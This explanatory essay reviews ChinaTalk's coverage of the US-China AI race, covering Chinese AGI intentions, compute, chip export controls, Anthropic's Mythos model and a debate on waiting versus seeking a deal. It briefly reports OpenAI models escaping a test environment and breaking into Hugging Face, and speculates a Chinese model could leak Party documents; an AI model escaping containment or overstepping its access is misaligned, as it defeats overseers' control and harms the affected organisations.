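# ChinaTalk on the US-China AI race and the prospects for cooperation

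## What is ChinaTalk, and what race is it arguing about?

ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. Jordan Schneider started it in 2017 while he was a graduate student at Peking University, and still edits it. Much of its recent work is about artificial intelligence. Its writers and guests disagree about whether China is racing the United States to build machines that can do whatever people can do, and what the two governments should do about it.

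### The publication

Schneider studied history at Yale and worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater. In summer 2026, he told the writer Sebastian Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that he was sick of the job and applied to every fellowship he could find that would send him to Asia. He stayed in China for three years.

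For a long time ChinaTalk was a sideline. In 2023 Schneider applied for funding on Manifund, a site that matches donors with projects. He reported 26,000 subscribers and a budget of $35,000 a year, and called ChinaTalk a media outfit, not a think tank. In January 2025 he announced in ChinaTalk that it had 50,000 subscribers, its first two full-time employees and a plan to become a think tank. On its website ChinaTalk now describes itself as a hybrid of the two and lists a team of five.

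ChinaTalk's funding has also changed. In 2023 Schneider had income from subscriptions and occasional advertisements, but no outside funding. He pitched donors partly on AI safety, arguing that global coordination would be easier if people abroad understood Chinese thinking on AI. ChinaTalk now names past grant-makers that include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, a Washington think tank) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's grant is directly relevant here because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the best-known advocates of an American lead over China. ChinaTalk doesn't give dates or amounts for the grants. It also sells advertising, and Schneider invites offers for sponsored content and paid interviews. This doesn't prove that a funder shaped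 any article, and ChinaTalk has published work that undercuts a premise of Amodei's case.

That work, an anonymous essay published in ChinaTalk in April 2025, also shows why readers need to check who is speaking. It stages a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. The author sides mostly with the Skeptic, so quoting the Believer as ChinaTalk's view reverses the essay's conclusion. The risk of misattribution is milder in other formats. Claims in an interview are the guest's, and claims in a translation are the Chinese author's. Staff essays and guest pieces can contradict each other.

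The date of each claim also matters. In January 2025 Schneider wrote that the gap between Western and Chinese models had nearly disappeared. A year and a half later he told Mallaby that since ChatGPT's release the gap had shrunk from 18 months to nine, grown back to 12 and then fallen to perhaps six.

### Some vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all relevant cognitive tasks. ChinaTalk's writers call people "AGI-pilled" if they believe that such AI is likely within years, not decades, and worth very large investment now. It is unclear exactly when AI would count as AGI. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that nobody will be notified when AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it already has. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能,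 is also ambiguous because it can mean merely "general-purpose AI".

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad. The most important here are American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which the Biden administration greatly expanded in October 2022.

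An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models this way, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers. Edelman compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison is a little generous because, as he acknowledges, a developer can publish the parameters and still keep the training data secret. The important difference for safety is that a company can switch off a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight one.

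### The race, as Americans describe it

Doug Burgum, now Interior Secretary, said at his confirmation hearing in January 2025 that the United States would lose "the AI arms race to China" without more "baseload" electricity (Fortune, 2025). Baseload electricity is supplied around the clock, and Burgum wanted more of it from coal and other sources.

Two months later OpenAI sent the White House a letter with its proposals for a national AI plan. It described an American industry approaching AGI and a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In October OpenAI (2025) repeated the date in an appeal for more power generation, writing that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. The date matches a goal China's State Council set in 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030. But that goal was for AI in general, and OpenAI's first letter mentions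 it in the same sentence as AGI, so a reader could easily assume that China's goal was about AGI too.

Amodei's argument is more of a strategy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from spring 2026, summarises the "entente" he proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals key chips. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in return for liberalising. States that refused would face a superior, AI-enhanced military.

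Others have called for a "Manhattan Project for AI", an urgent state programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had already begun an AGI Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

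Transformer more broadly accuses companies of using the China race to win contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation. For example, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. Such warnings could be right even if they are self-interested, and Transformer concedes that some advocates are sincere. (Its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Edelman thinks American politicians mostly use the race to justify policies after the fact, while in China the competitive drive is more deeply ingrained.

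The Americans don't agree on what winning the race means either. For Amodei, it means reaching powerful AI. For David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser in the White House and still influential outside it, it means that the world runs on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another Trump adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Officials can therefore talk about an AI race without believing in a race to AGI.

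### Four claims in one word

Someone who argues from the race to a policy usually relies on four separate claims:

- China's leaders want AGI and are pursuing it.
- Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
- Whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting advantage.
- Cooperation with China on AI is therefore unwise.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and care much less about AGI, a machine that equals people at everything. If Chan is right, we can learn little from strong Chinese models about whether Beijing is aiming at AGI. The staged debate, which was written anonymously, is deliberately limited to what China intends and leaves out what it could achieve.

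How far China is behind the US depends on what is measured. Edelman says estimates range from three to 18 months. Those figures compare the best models, and Schneider thinks compute, where China is much further behind, matters more in the long run.

The argument depends most on the claim about a lasting advantage, which also has the least direct evidence because no country has yet won such a race. Transformer traces the claim to ideas that spread in Washington after ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and the first to have it would hold a "decisive strategic advantage". Suddenness is essential because a leader six months ahead gains lasting power only if it can do something in that time that its rival cannot later undo or copy. If AI instead resembles electricity, as China's economic planners have written, being first matters less than using it widely.

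Someone who accepts all of this can still support cooperation, because a criminal group that gets hold of a dangerous model could harm both competitors, whichever of them built it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, wrote in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. That same spring, as Transformer notes, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead.

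Talk of a race can itself also make cooperation harder. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's framing made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the effect is plausible because hawks in each country can quote hawks in the other.

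### Claude Mythos and the turn in Washington

In April 2026 the dangers of AI became much more concrete for American officials. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic chose a staged release, giving selected defenders access before others, and did not put the model on general sale. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The Trump administration had come into office deriding such caution. Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit in February 2025 that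 "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Now the White House opposed even Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Independent testing partly supports the alarm. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

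By early May, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, was saying that future models should go through a process that proves them safe, "just like an FDA drug". *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) discussed his remark alongside new agreements under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would let a government centre test models before release. The centre was the Biden-era AI Safety Institute, which had been renamed to remove the word "safety".

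The policy that followed was much weaker than Hassett's comparison had suggested. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony in May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recounted on the legal site Lawfare. On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. Some officials had wanted a compulsory scheme, and Sacks helped defeat them, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*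 (2026).

Then, in mid-June, the administration went much further and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, so the company suspended access for everyone. The government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers early access to future models.

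Observers disagree about how much had changed. Mallaby called it a "180". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded from the June order that worry over Mythos had barely altered the administration's approach, while the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) found a small but meaningful shift. The text of the order better supports CSIS's view. But the Fable episode suggests that more had changed, because the government took a model off the market for two weeks just after disclaiming any power to license models.

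The administration's view of China changed less. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House still regarded beating China as an existential priority. Anthropic presented Mythos as one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead". Schneider explains the change in Washington by saying that, before Mythos, officials there thought AI was nothing stranger than a promising new industry. He told Mallaby that Chinese leaders still think so.

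## Do China's leaders put AGI first?

When Schneider said that Chinese leaders see AI as one more promising industry, he took a side in an older argument. The fullest version of that argument is an anonymous debate that ChinaTalk published on 2 April 2025. The two debaters, the Believer and the Skeptic, agree that Beijing cares a great deal about AI but disagree about whether Beijing has AGI in mind and expects it soon.

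The Believer points to a 2014 state semiconductor fund, the 2017 national AI plan and Xi Jinping's 2018 statement that AI would have a "profound impact" on the economy and world politics. The Skeptic answers that officials spent those years on narrow uses such as facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. Their much-advertised AI "megaproject" cost about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

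### What does 通用人工智能 mean?

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, a group of some two dozen top Communist Party leaders, stressed the development of 通用人工智能. China's top leaders had not used the term before. The Believer takes it to mean AGI, while the Skeptic prefers a more modest sense that would cover a chatbot that translates, summarises and writes code. Party newspapers usually explain such announcements. A couple of months later, an article in the People's Daily explained this one by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and said the general-purpose kind was still in its "early stages".

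The article shows how the Party wanted readers to understand the term, but not what the leaders had in mind. The Believer reasonably objects that almost everyone interested in AI was talking about human-level machines at the time.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then included "AGI" in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size. Officials who thought they were funding human-level AI would have been unlikely to settle for so few chips, at least if they meant to build it the American way. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI programmes, but the details were mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

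In February 2026, Kyle Chan wrote in his newsletter, High Capacity, that the few official texts containing the term 通用人工智能 seemed to mean general-purpose AI rather than AGI. A month later, China's new Five-Year Plan made that reading harder to maintain. The plan promises to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能, and its next sentence promotes 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models. Zilan Qian argues in a 2026 ChinaTalk guest post, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, that the planners must now mean AGI by the first term, because they treat it as separate from the second.

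She has a good point about the wording. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", as translated in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). City officials were counting existing chatbots as 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence), which the national planners no longer do. Still, "explore" is a cautious verb. Qian, who calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

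Outside government, people use the English abbreviation even more loosely. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian studied "Way to AGI", a collaborative website for AI hobbyists that had drawn more than two million visitors by September 2025. Among hundreds of documents, she found two about AGI as a concept. Of the 129 foreign sources the site recommends, three focus explicitly on AGI. Much of the site's other material teaches people to build and sell simple chatbots, and some of the teachers make their money from the learners. Hobbyists' views are little evidence of the Politburo's, but the wiki is a good reason not to judge Chinese interest in AGI by how often people mention the term.

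Silence about AGI is no better a guide to China's priorities. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. The laboratory also fed records of the system's work back into training. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Americans in the field would call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, and many of them expect it to lead to AGI. Qian points out that neither organisation used the phrase. She doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating code is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

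### Founders and investors

Several Chinese founders say they want AGI. "Our destination is AGI," says Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made a commercial case for it, arguing that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry on earth. Other bosses disagree. Baidu's Robin Li said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should concentrate on practical problems of development.

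Qian finds that many Chinese founders and scientists describe a path to AGI in which AI improves by acting in the physical world. The usual American plan stays inside data centres, where AI would write the code and do the research for its own successor. Zhang Peng, who heads Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), would first build a "brain" that handles language and images, then give it hands and feet, let it act, and use the results to retrain it. This approach is slower because robots have to act in real time, but Qian suspects it appeals partly because it makes a shortage of chips matter less. Chinese labs don't all agree on it, though. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai itself treats coding agents as central.

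Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society heard a plainer definition of AGI at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese labs take AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. That is close to what many Americans mean by AGI. The two sides differ more over how soon they expect it and how much else they are willing to give up for it.

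In early 2025 these founders had little money by American standards. Alibaba had invested $1 billion in Moonshot, and Alibaba and Tencent together had invested $341 million in Zhipu, while Microsoft had invested $14 billion in OpenAI. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, compared with OpenAI's $300 billion. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. DeepSeek's success made some of them less skeptical of AGI. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu, who had called AGI's advocates "delusional" a year before, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

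The Skeptic's figures on start-ups are now out of date. In July 2026 a headline in 每经网's *中共中央政治局：扎实推进“六张网”规划建设 深入实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, put Moonshot's latest funding round at more than $3.5 billion, which is more than any of those start-ups had been worth 15 months earlier.

DeepSeek's position has changed more. In early 2025, all its money came from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk discussion from July 2026, staff writer Irene Zhang said it had since raised about 50 billion yuan, or roughly $7.5 billion. The investors include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several state funds, among them the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund.

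Graylin describes DeepSeek as "partially state-owned" and thinks its valuation depends on the expectation that the state will support it. Zhang doubts that Liang has accepted the role of national champion. Liang invested 20 billion yuan of his own money, two-fifths of the round, to keep control, and she thinks state funds would have been willing to invest more. Neither gives the size of the state's stake in DeepSeek, the Chinese company best known for wanting AGI, but the state paid little for that stake, since all the outside investors together supplied only about $4.5 billion.

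### Too few chips, or too little belief?

The Skeptic relies heavily on two comparisons between Chinese and American investment. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years for cloud and AI hardware, or about $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Amazon spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion.

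These comparisons are rough, but no likely correction would close the gap. The bank was offering loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing to the whole industry, including robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, so only part of its $28 billion a year would go to large data centres. Stargate's figure was for intended spending. Amazon's total includes warehouses, but Microsoft's, which is nearly as large, does not.

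The gap has probably grown since. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. That averages about $160 billion each. If Alibaba has kept to its 2025 plan, it is spending about a ninth of that average.

Low spending could mean that Chinese leaders and investors don't believe in AGI, or that they can't get the chips. The Believer thinks companies would build huge clusters if they could. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for ten clusters of 100,000. But the chips are spread across small, often underused data centres, so the Skeptic concludes that "belief in AGI" is the real bottleneck.

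That conclusion is too quick, because a million chips with different makers, speeds and owners can't simply be combined into ten clusters. The chips are also scattered for another reason. A contributor to the *Forum* on the Five-Year Plan run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. Local officials can waste chips this way whatever they think of AGI.

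Chinese AI companies clearly want more compute than they can get at home. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the world's best, and Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on foreign hardware that they access through partners abroad.

The government's conduct supports the Skeptic better. Brookings notes that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the winner would keep its lead, would have had strong reason to let its companies buy the chips. Schneider reasons similarly in *Kimi and Xi* that Chinese leaders with longer timelines can more easily tell ByteDance and Alibaba to make do. But a government that cared about AGI and expected a long contest might also refuse to depend on a rival's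 chips, so the limits are better evidence that Beijing sees no urgency than that it lacks interest in AGI.

### What Xi has said since

The debate covers only China's intentions, and its author sided with the Skeptic. The author found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no "whole nation" (举国) effort to pool resources for it. Evidence against this view would include the government or major investors radically centralising resources while changing their tone in public, the author wrote. But as Zhang has pointed out, a strategic programme could be secret, so public signs might not reveal it.

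Xi used some of the missing vocabulary three weeks later, on 25 April 2025, when he chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an expert lectures the leaders for much of two hours, after months of preparation and sometimes several rehearsals, and Xi then gives his own view. According to the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he invoked the "whole nation" system and spoke of winning superiority in AI. But he called for concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and did not mention AGI.

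A second anonymous essay in ChinaTalk called the session "a continuation of ambiguity". Its author thought Xi's stress on applications ruled out any single technological goal, but that his plans to coordinate compute and share data would also suit a push for general intelligence. That ambiguity persists in the Five-Year Plan. Central planners now want more say over where data centres go. This looks a little like the centralisation the debate's author told readers to watch for, but the contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* explains it as an attempt to stop local waste.

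The Politburo has not returned to the subject with urgency. An official list of its study sessions, 人民网's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, includes five more between June 2025 and April 2026, on Party discipline, religion, online content, future industries and disaster relief.

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave his most substantial speech on AI so far, at WAIC. 央视网's *天天学习丨中南海月刊（2026.07）* (2026), a state media summary, lists his four themes as openness, safety, respect for different civilisations and global governance. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. ChinaTalk's staff concluded in *Kimi and Xi* that he regards AI as a "normal technology", one that spreads through the economy as earlier ones did and needs no special theory. Aqib Zakaria, a staff writer, thinks this explains why Xi can ask for AI that is both open to everyone and secure, which Americans tend to find contradictory.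 In Zakaria's reading, Xi's model is the internet, which is spread as widely as possible and protected with good cybersecurity. Schneider thinks Xi's view also explains the export drive, because a normal technology is something to sell cheaply to the whole world.

This reading fits Xi's policies better than it fits some of his remarks. He also asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think, and he insisted that AI must always remain under human control, which few leaders would say about an ordinary export. But he was addressing foreigners, and Schneider compared the speech to Xi's 2017 address at Davos, a defence of open trade that came weeks before China began a campaign of economic coercion against South Korea. Schneider thinks Beijing might change its tone abruptly once it has to deal with a Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos.

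The leaders' statements to their own officials are better evidence. At a Politburo meeting on the economy on 30 July, they called for deeper work on "AI+", the programme for putting AI into existing industries, and for new forms of "intelligent economy" and better AI governance, 每经网 reported. They also asked for breakthroughs in frontier technology, but in general terms and without naming AGI.

### A strategic goal, or several races?

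Hannas and colleagues reach a very different conclusion from the Skeptic's. They call general AI a "key strategic goal" of research in both countries and describe it as a state-sponsored goal in China, where scientists pursue it through language models, systems modelled on the brain, and robots that learn by acting. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares progress in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real aim is to reach the moon. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) dates the ambition to the 2017 plan, which already called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities".

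If they are right, the Skeptic's sums are somewhat weaker evidence. Scientists who expect AGI to come from brain-like systems or robots have less reason to want 100,000 chips in one building, so modest spending on compute would not show that they don't believe in AGI. Hannas and colleagues can also cite officials such as Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice minister of science. He said in March 2024 that China must explore general AI in multiple ways, including embodied and group intelligence. Two years later, both appeared in the Five-Year Plan's passage on 通用人工智能.

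The evidence is much stronger on what scientists want than on what the leadership puts first. Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 papers and chose 24 as examples of Chinese work on the weaknesses of language models. This selection shows that the research exists but doesn't measure the state's commitment, and some of the papers are about ordinary improvements such as more efficient fine-tuning. Hannas and colleagues' own doubts that language models could reason now look mistaken, but a government can sincerely back the wrong method. Qian also reports that state-backed laboratories creatively interpret AI+ to justify their research on AGI, which they would have less need to do if AGI were already the government's top priority.

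Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* fits the leaders' behaviour better. In its account, Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They save compute by storing a model's parameters as less precise numbers, which can halve the memory it needs. They give models away to attract users, then sell services around them. They also have an advantage in robots, cars and phones because China already makes the hardware cheaply and in large numbers. Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers, though according to the commentary, this is only part of the explanation.

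The two accounts overlap most on robots. Zhang Peng would see a robot that learns from its mistakes as a step toward AGI, while a planner may see it as a replacement for workers China will lack because of its low birth rate. Qian thinks officials probably have the worker shortage in mind when they support embodied AI. The state can therefore fund a good deal of AGI research without having decided to race for AGI.

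## Should Washington rely on its computing lead or seek a deal now?

Leaders who see AI as a normal technology have little reason to negotiate over its dangers. Washington could press them for a deal anyway, or it could wait and rely on its lead in compute. Schneider and Mallaby debated this choice in late July 2026 on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. That week OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Mallaby wanted a deal on Chinese open-weight models soon, while Schneider thought Washington had time to wait.

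### Schneider's case for waiting

Schneider expects neither country to have much of an advantage in talent or data, because a Chinese company can steal a model's parameters, imitate American methods or pay people to produce training data. He therefore expects compute to determine how much each country gains from AI.

He estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much compute as China. He expects that ratio to last five years because one can count the factories and tools that TSMC, Samsung and Intel will use to make chips, and those that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will use. The American lead is smaller, since the ratio includes every country outside China. Chinese companies also rent some of the chips outside China, for example in Malaysia.

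Schneider thinks this ratio matters more than the gap between the best models, because training a model takes far less compute than running it for millions of customers. In *Kimi and Xi*, the ChinaTalk staff discussion, he said that if free Chinese models wiped out the American labs' profits, research would probably slow down, but the world outside China would still have ten times as many AI agents at work as China. Zakaria was less sure that compute was so decisive. He said export controls were supposed to widen the gap between the models, but it wasn't widening much.

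Schneider also argues that a lead in models gives Americans time to find and repair software flaws before anyone can exploit them with a Chinese model. He adds that even if the best Chinese model caught up, China's Ministry of State Security would have a tenth or perhaps a hundredth as many chips to run it on. He expects two or three "awkward" years, after which programmers will be able to prove that important software is secure.

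Finally, he expects Beijing to change its mind without much help. He sees a 70% chance that a Chinese model will do something like what OpenAI's models did, perhaps releasing secret Party documents, and a 30% chance that developers will first learn to control their models well enough to prevent this. He takes it for granted that the Chinese state would respond to such an incident. Once Beijing recognises the danger, he thinks, Washington may not need a summit or concessions.

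He cites climate change as a precedent, since the Chinese government convinced itself during the 2010s that it was a problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gave more of that history in ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast *China's Mythos Moment*. On his first visit to China, in 2008, he picked up a state newspaper whose top headline called climate change a Western plot. Chinese scientists were eventually persuaded, and air pollution and the chance to dominate green energy gave the leaders further reasons to act. Sheehan concedes that AI safety may not offer China new industries in the same way. The comparison is also discouraging because the change took years, and the American lead in models is a matter of months.

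### The H20 and the chips that run models

*Ban the H20*, a guest post by Venkat Somala that ChinaTalk published on 7 March 2025, helps explain why this kind of compute matters. Somala urged Washington to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls.

The controls mainly limited how fast chips could calculate and exchange data with each other, which matters most for training. Running a trained model, called inference, often depends more on memory. A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment it has to read stored data about all the text so far. In long tasks, the processor spends much of its time waiting for that data. The H20 calculates more slowly than Nvidia's H100, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster, so it could produce up to 20% more text per second in some uses. By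 one estimate, Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, and most of them probably went to China.

Somala also argued that inference was becoming a way to improve AI. Models that reason at length produce training data for their successors, and automated researchers need inference to design and run experiments. He and Schneider agree that how much AI a country can run matters most. But one of Somala's calculations shows that this depends on efficiency as well as the number of chips. If China had a fifteenth of America's hardware and ran its models 30 times as efficiently, it could do twice as much inference. The efficiency figure was generous to China. It came from comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1, which cost about 27 times as much to run, and American companies can adopt efficient methods too.

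The United States banned H20 exports in April 2025 but later allowed them in return for a 15% fee, as Schneider and his guests discussed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Trump then approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The compute lead therefore depends partly on what future presidents allow Nvidia to sell. China's own factories look like the smaller threat for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia.

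### Mallaby's objections

Mallaby thinks David Sacks's position is coherent. Sacks wants the US to build the best models as fast as possible, use them to secure American systems and ignore what China releases. Mallaby thinks it is incoherent to slow American labs while Chinese labs carry on, as he thought the Trump administration was doing, because the threat would grow without better defences against it.

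Schneider replied that officials were also finding ways to slow China. They were angry about distillation, and could respond with sanctions, lawsuits or a ban on paying Chinese developers. Mallaby doubted that this would hurt companies with so little interest in revenue, and Schneider admitted that Washington hadn't yet used all of these tools. A better answer is that a staged release slows sales without stopping repairs, because selected defenders already have the model. Mallaby's objection is strongest when the government also denies defenders access, as the White House tried to do by opposing wider access to Mythos.

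He also pointed out that American companies do business everywhere, so someone would have to secure French banks as well as American ones. Schneider agreed and said he worried most about institutions such as the central banks of Nigeria and Kenya. Repairs can be slow even at rich companies. Lily Ottinger, another ChinaTalk staff writer, mentioned serious flaws in Microsoft's code that went unrepaired for eight years after bug-finders reported them, until attackers used them.

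Mallaby then objected that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once, a point he borrowed from the IRA's statement after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher. Schneider replied that hacking used to cost almost nothing, but hackers who rely on AI need millions of dollars' worth of chips. He hopes that as models grow, only governments will be able to afford such hacking.

His own staff's figures cast doubt on that hope. Zakaria said in *Kimi and Xi* that about a dozen chips, costing "a couple million" dollars, could run Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with over two trillion parameters. He thought any organisation or "evil rich guy" could manage that. He credited the point to Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, but Xu finds the cost of hardware more reassuring. Xu thinks a serious attacker would need far more chips, and spoke of keeping clusters of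 over 10,000 Nvidia chips out of the wrong hands.

Both figures could be right, because a dozen chips can run one copy of the model and a large campaign needs many copies. But one copy may be enough for an attacker who has plenty of time and needs to succeed only once. A tenfold lead in compute is therefore a reasonable defence against mass hacking by the Chinese state, but it offers little protection from a patient criminal gang.

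Mallaby said that a better American model might not protect people from biological weapons, because people walking through a shopping mall can't be "hardened" like software. "I don't have a good answer on this," Schneider replied, and suggested inviting another guest. Later he hoped that costs would restrict such weapons to states, in which case everyone would be hoping that North Korea, Putin and Xi didn't use them. Mallaby acknowledged that some people doubt AI will help anyone build a bioweapon. If they are wrong, the case for waiting is much weaker, because it relies on being able to repair whatever is vulnerable.

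Schneider also fell back on a longer-term argument, saying that over 10 or 20 years he would prefer the United States to have more compute. That may be right, but Mallaby was worried about the next few years. He still ended the conversation "somewhat reassured".

### Ding and the cost of chip controls

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks advocates of chip controls are in too much of a hurry. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he criticises a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic called for tighter controls and described two possible worlds in 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one without. Ding writes that since he entered the field in 2017, people have been telling him AGI is two years away.

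Ding also thinks powerful technologies spread slowly. He has studied more than ten of them, and found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly by changing communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls have time to backfire. They could push China to develop its own advanced chips, and lead suppliers to reorganise beyond the reach of future controls. He adds that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments want to use features built into chips to check that both sides are keeping an agreement.

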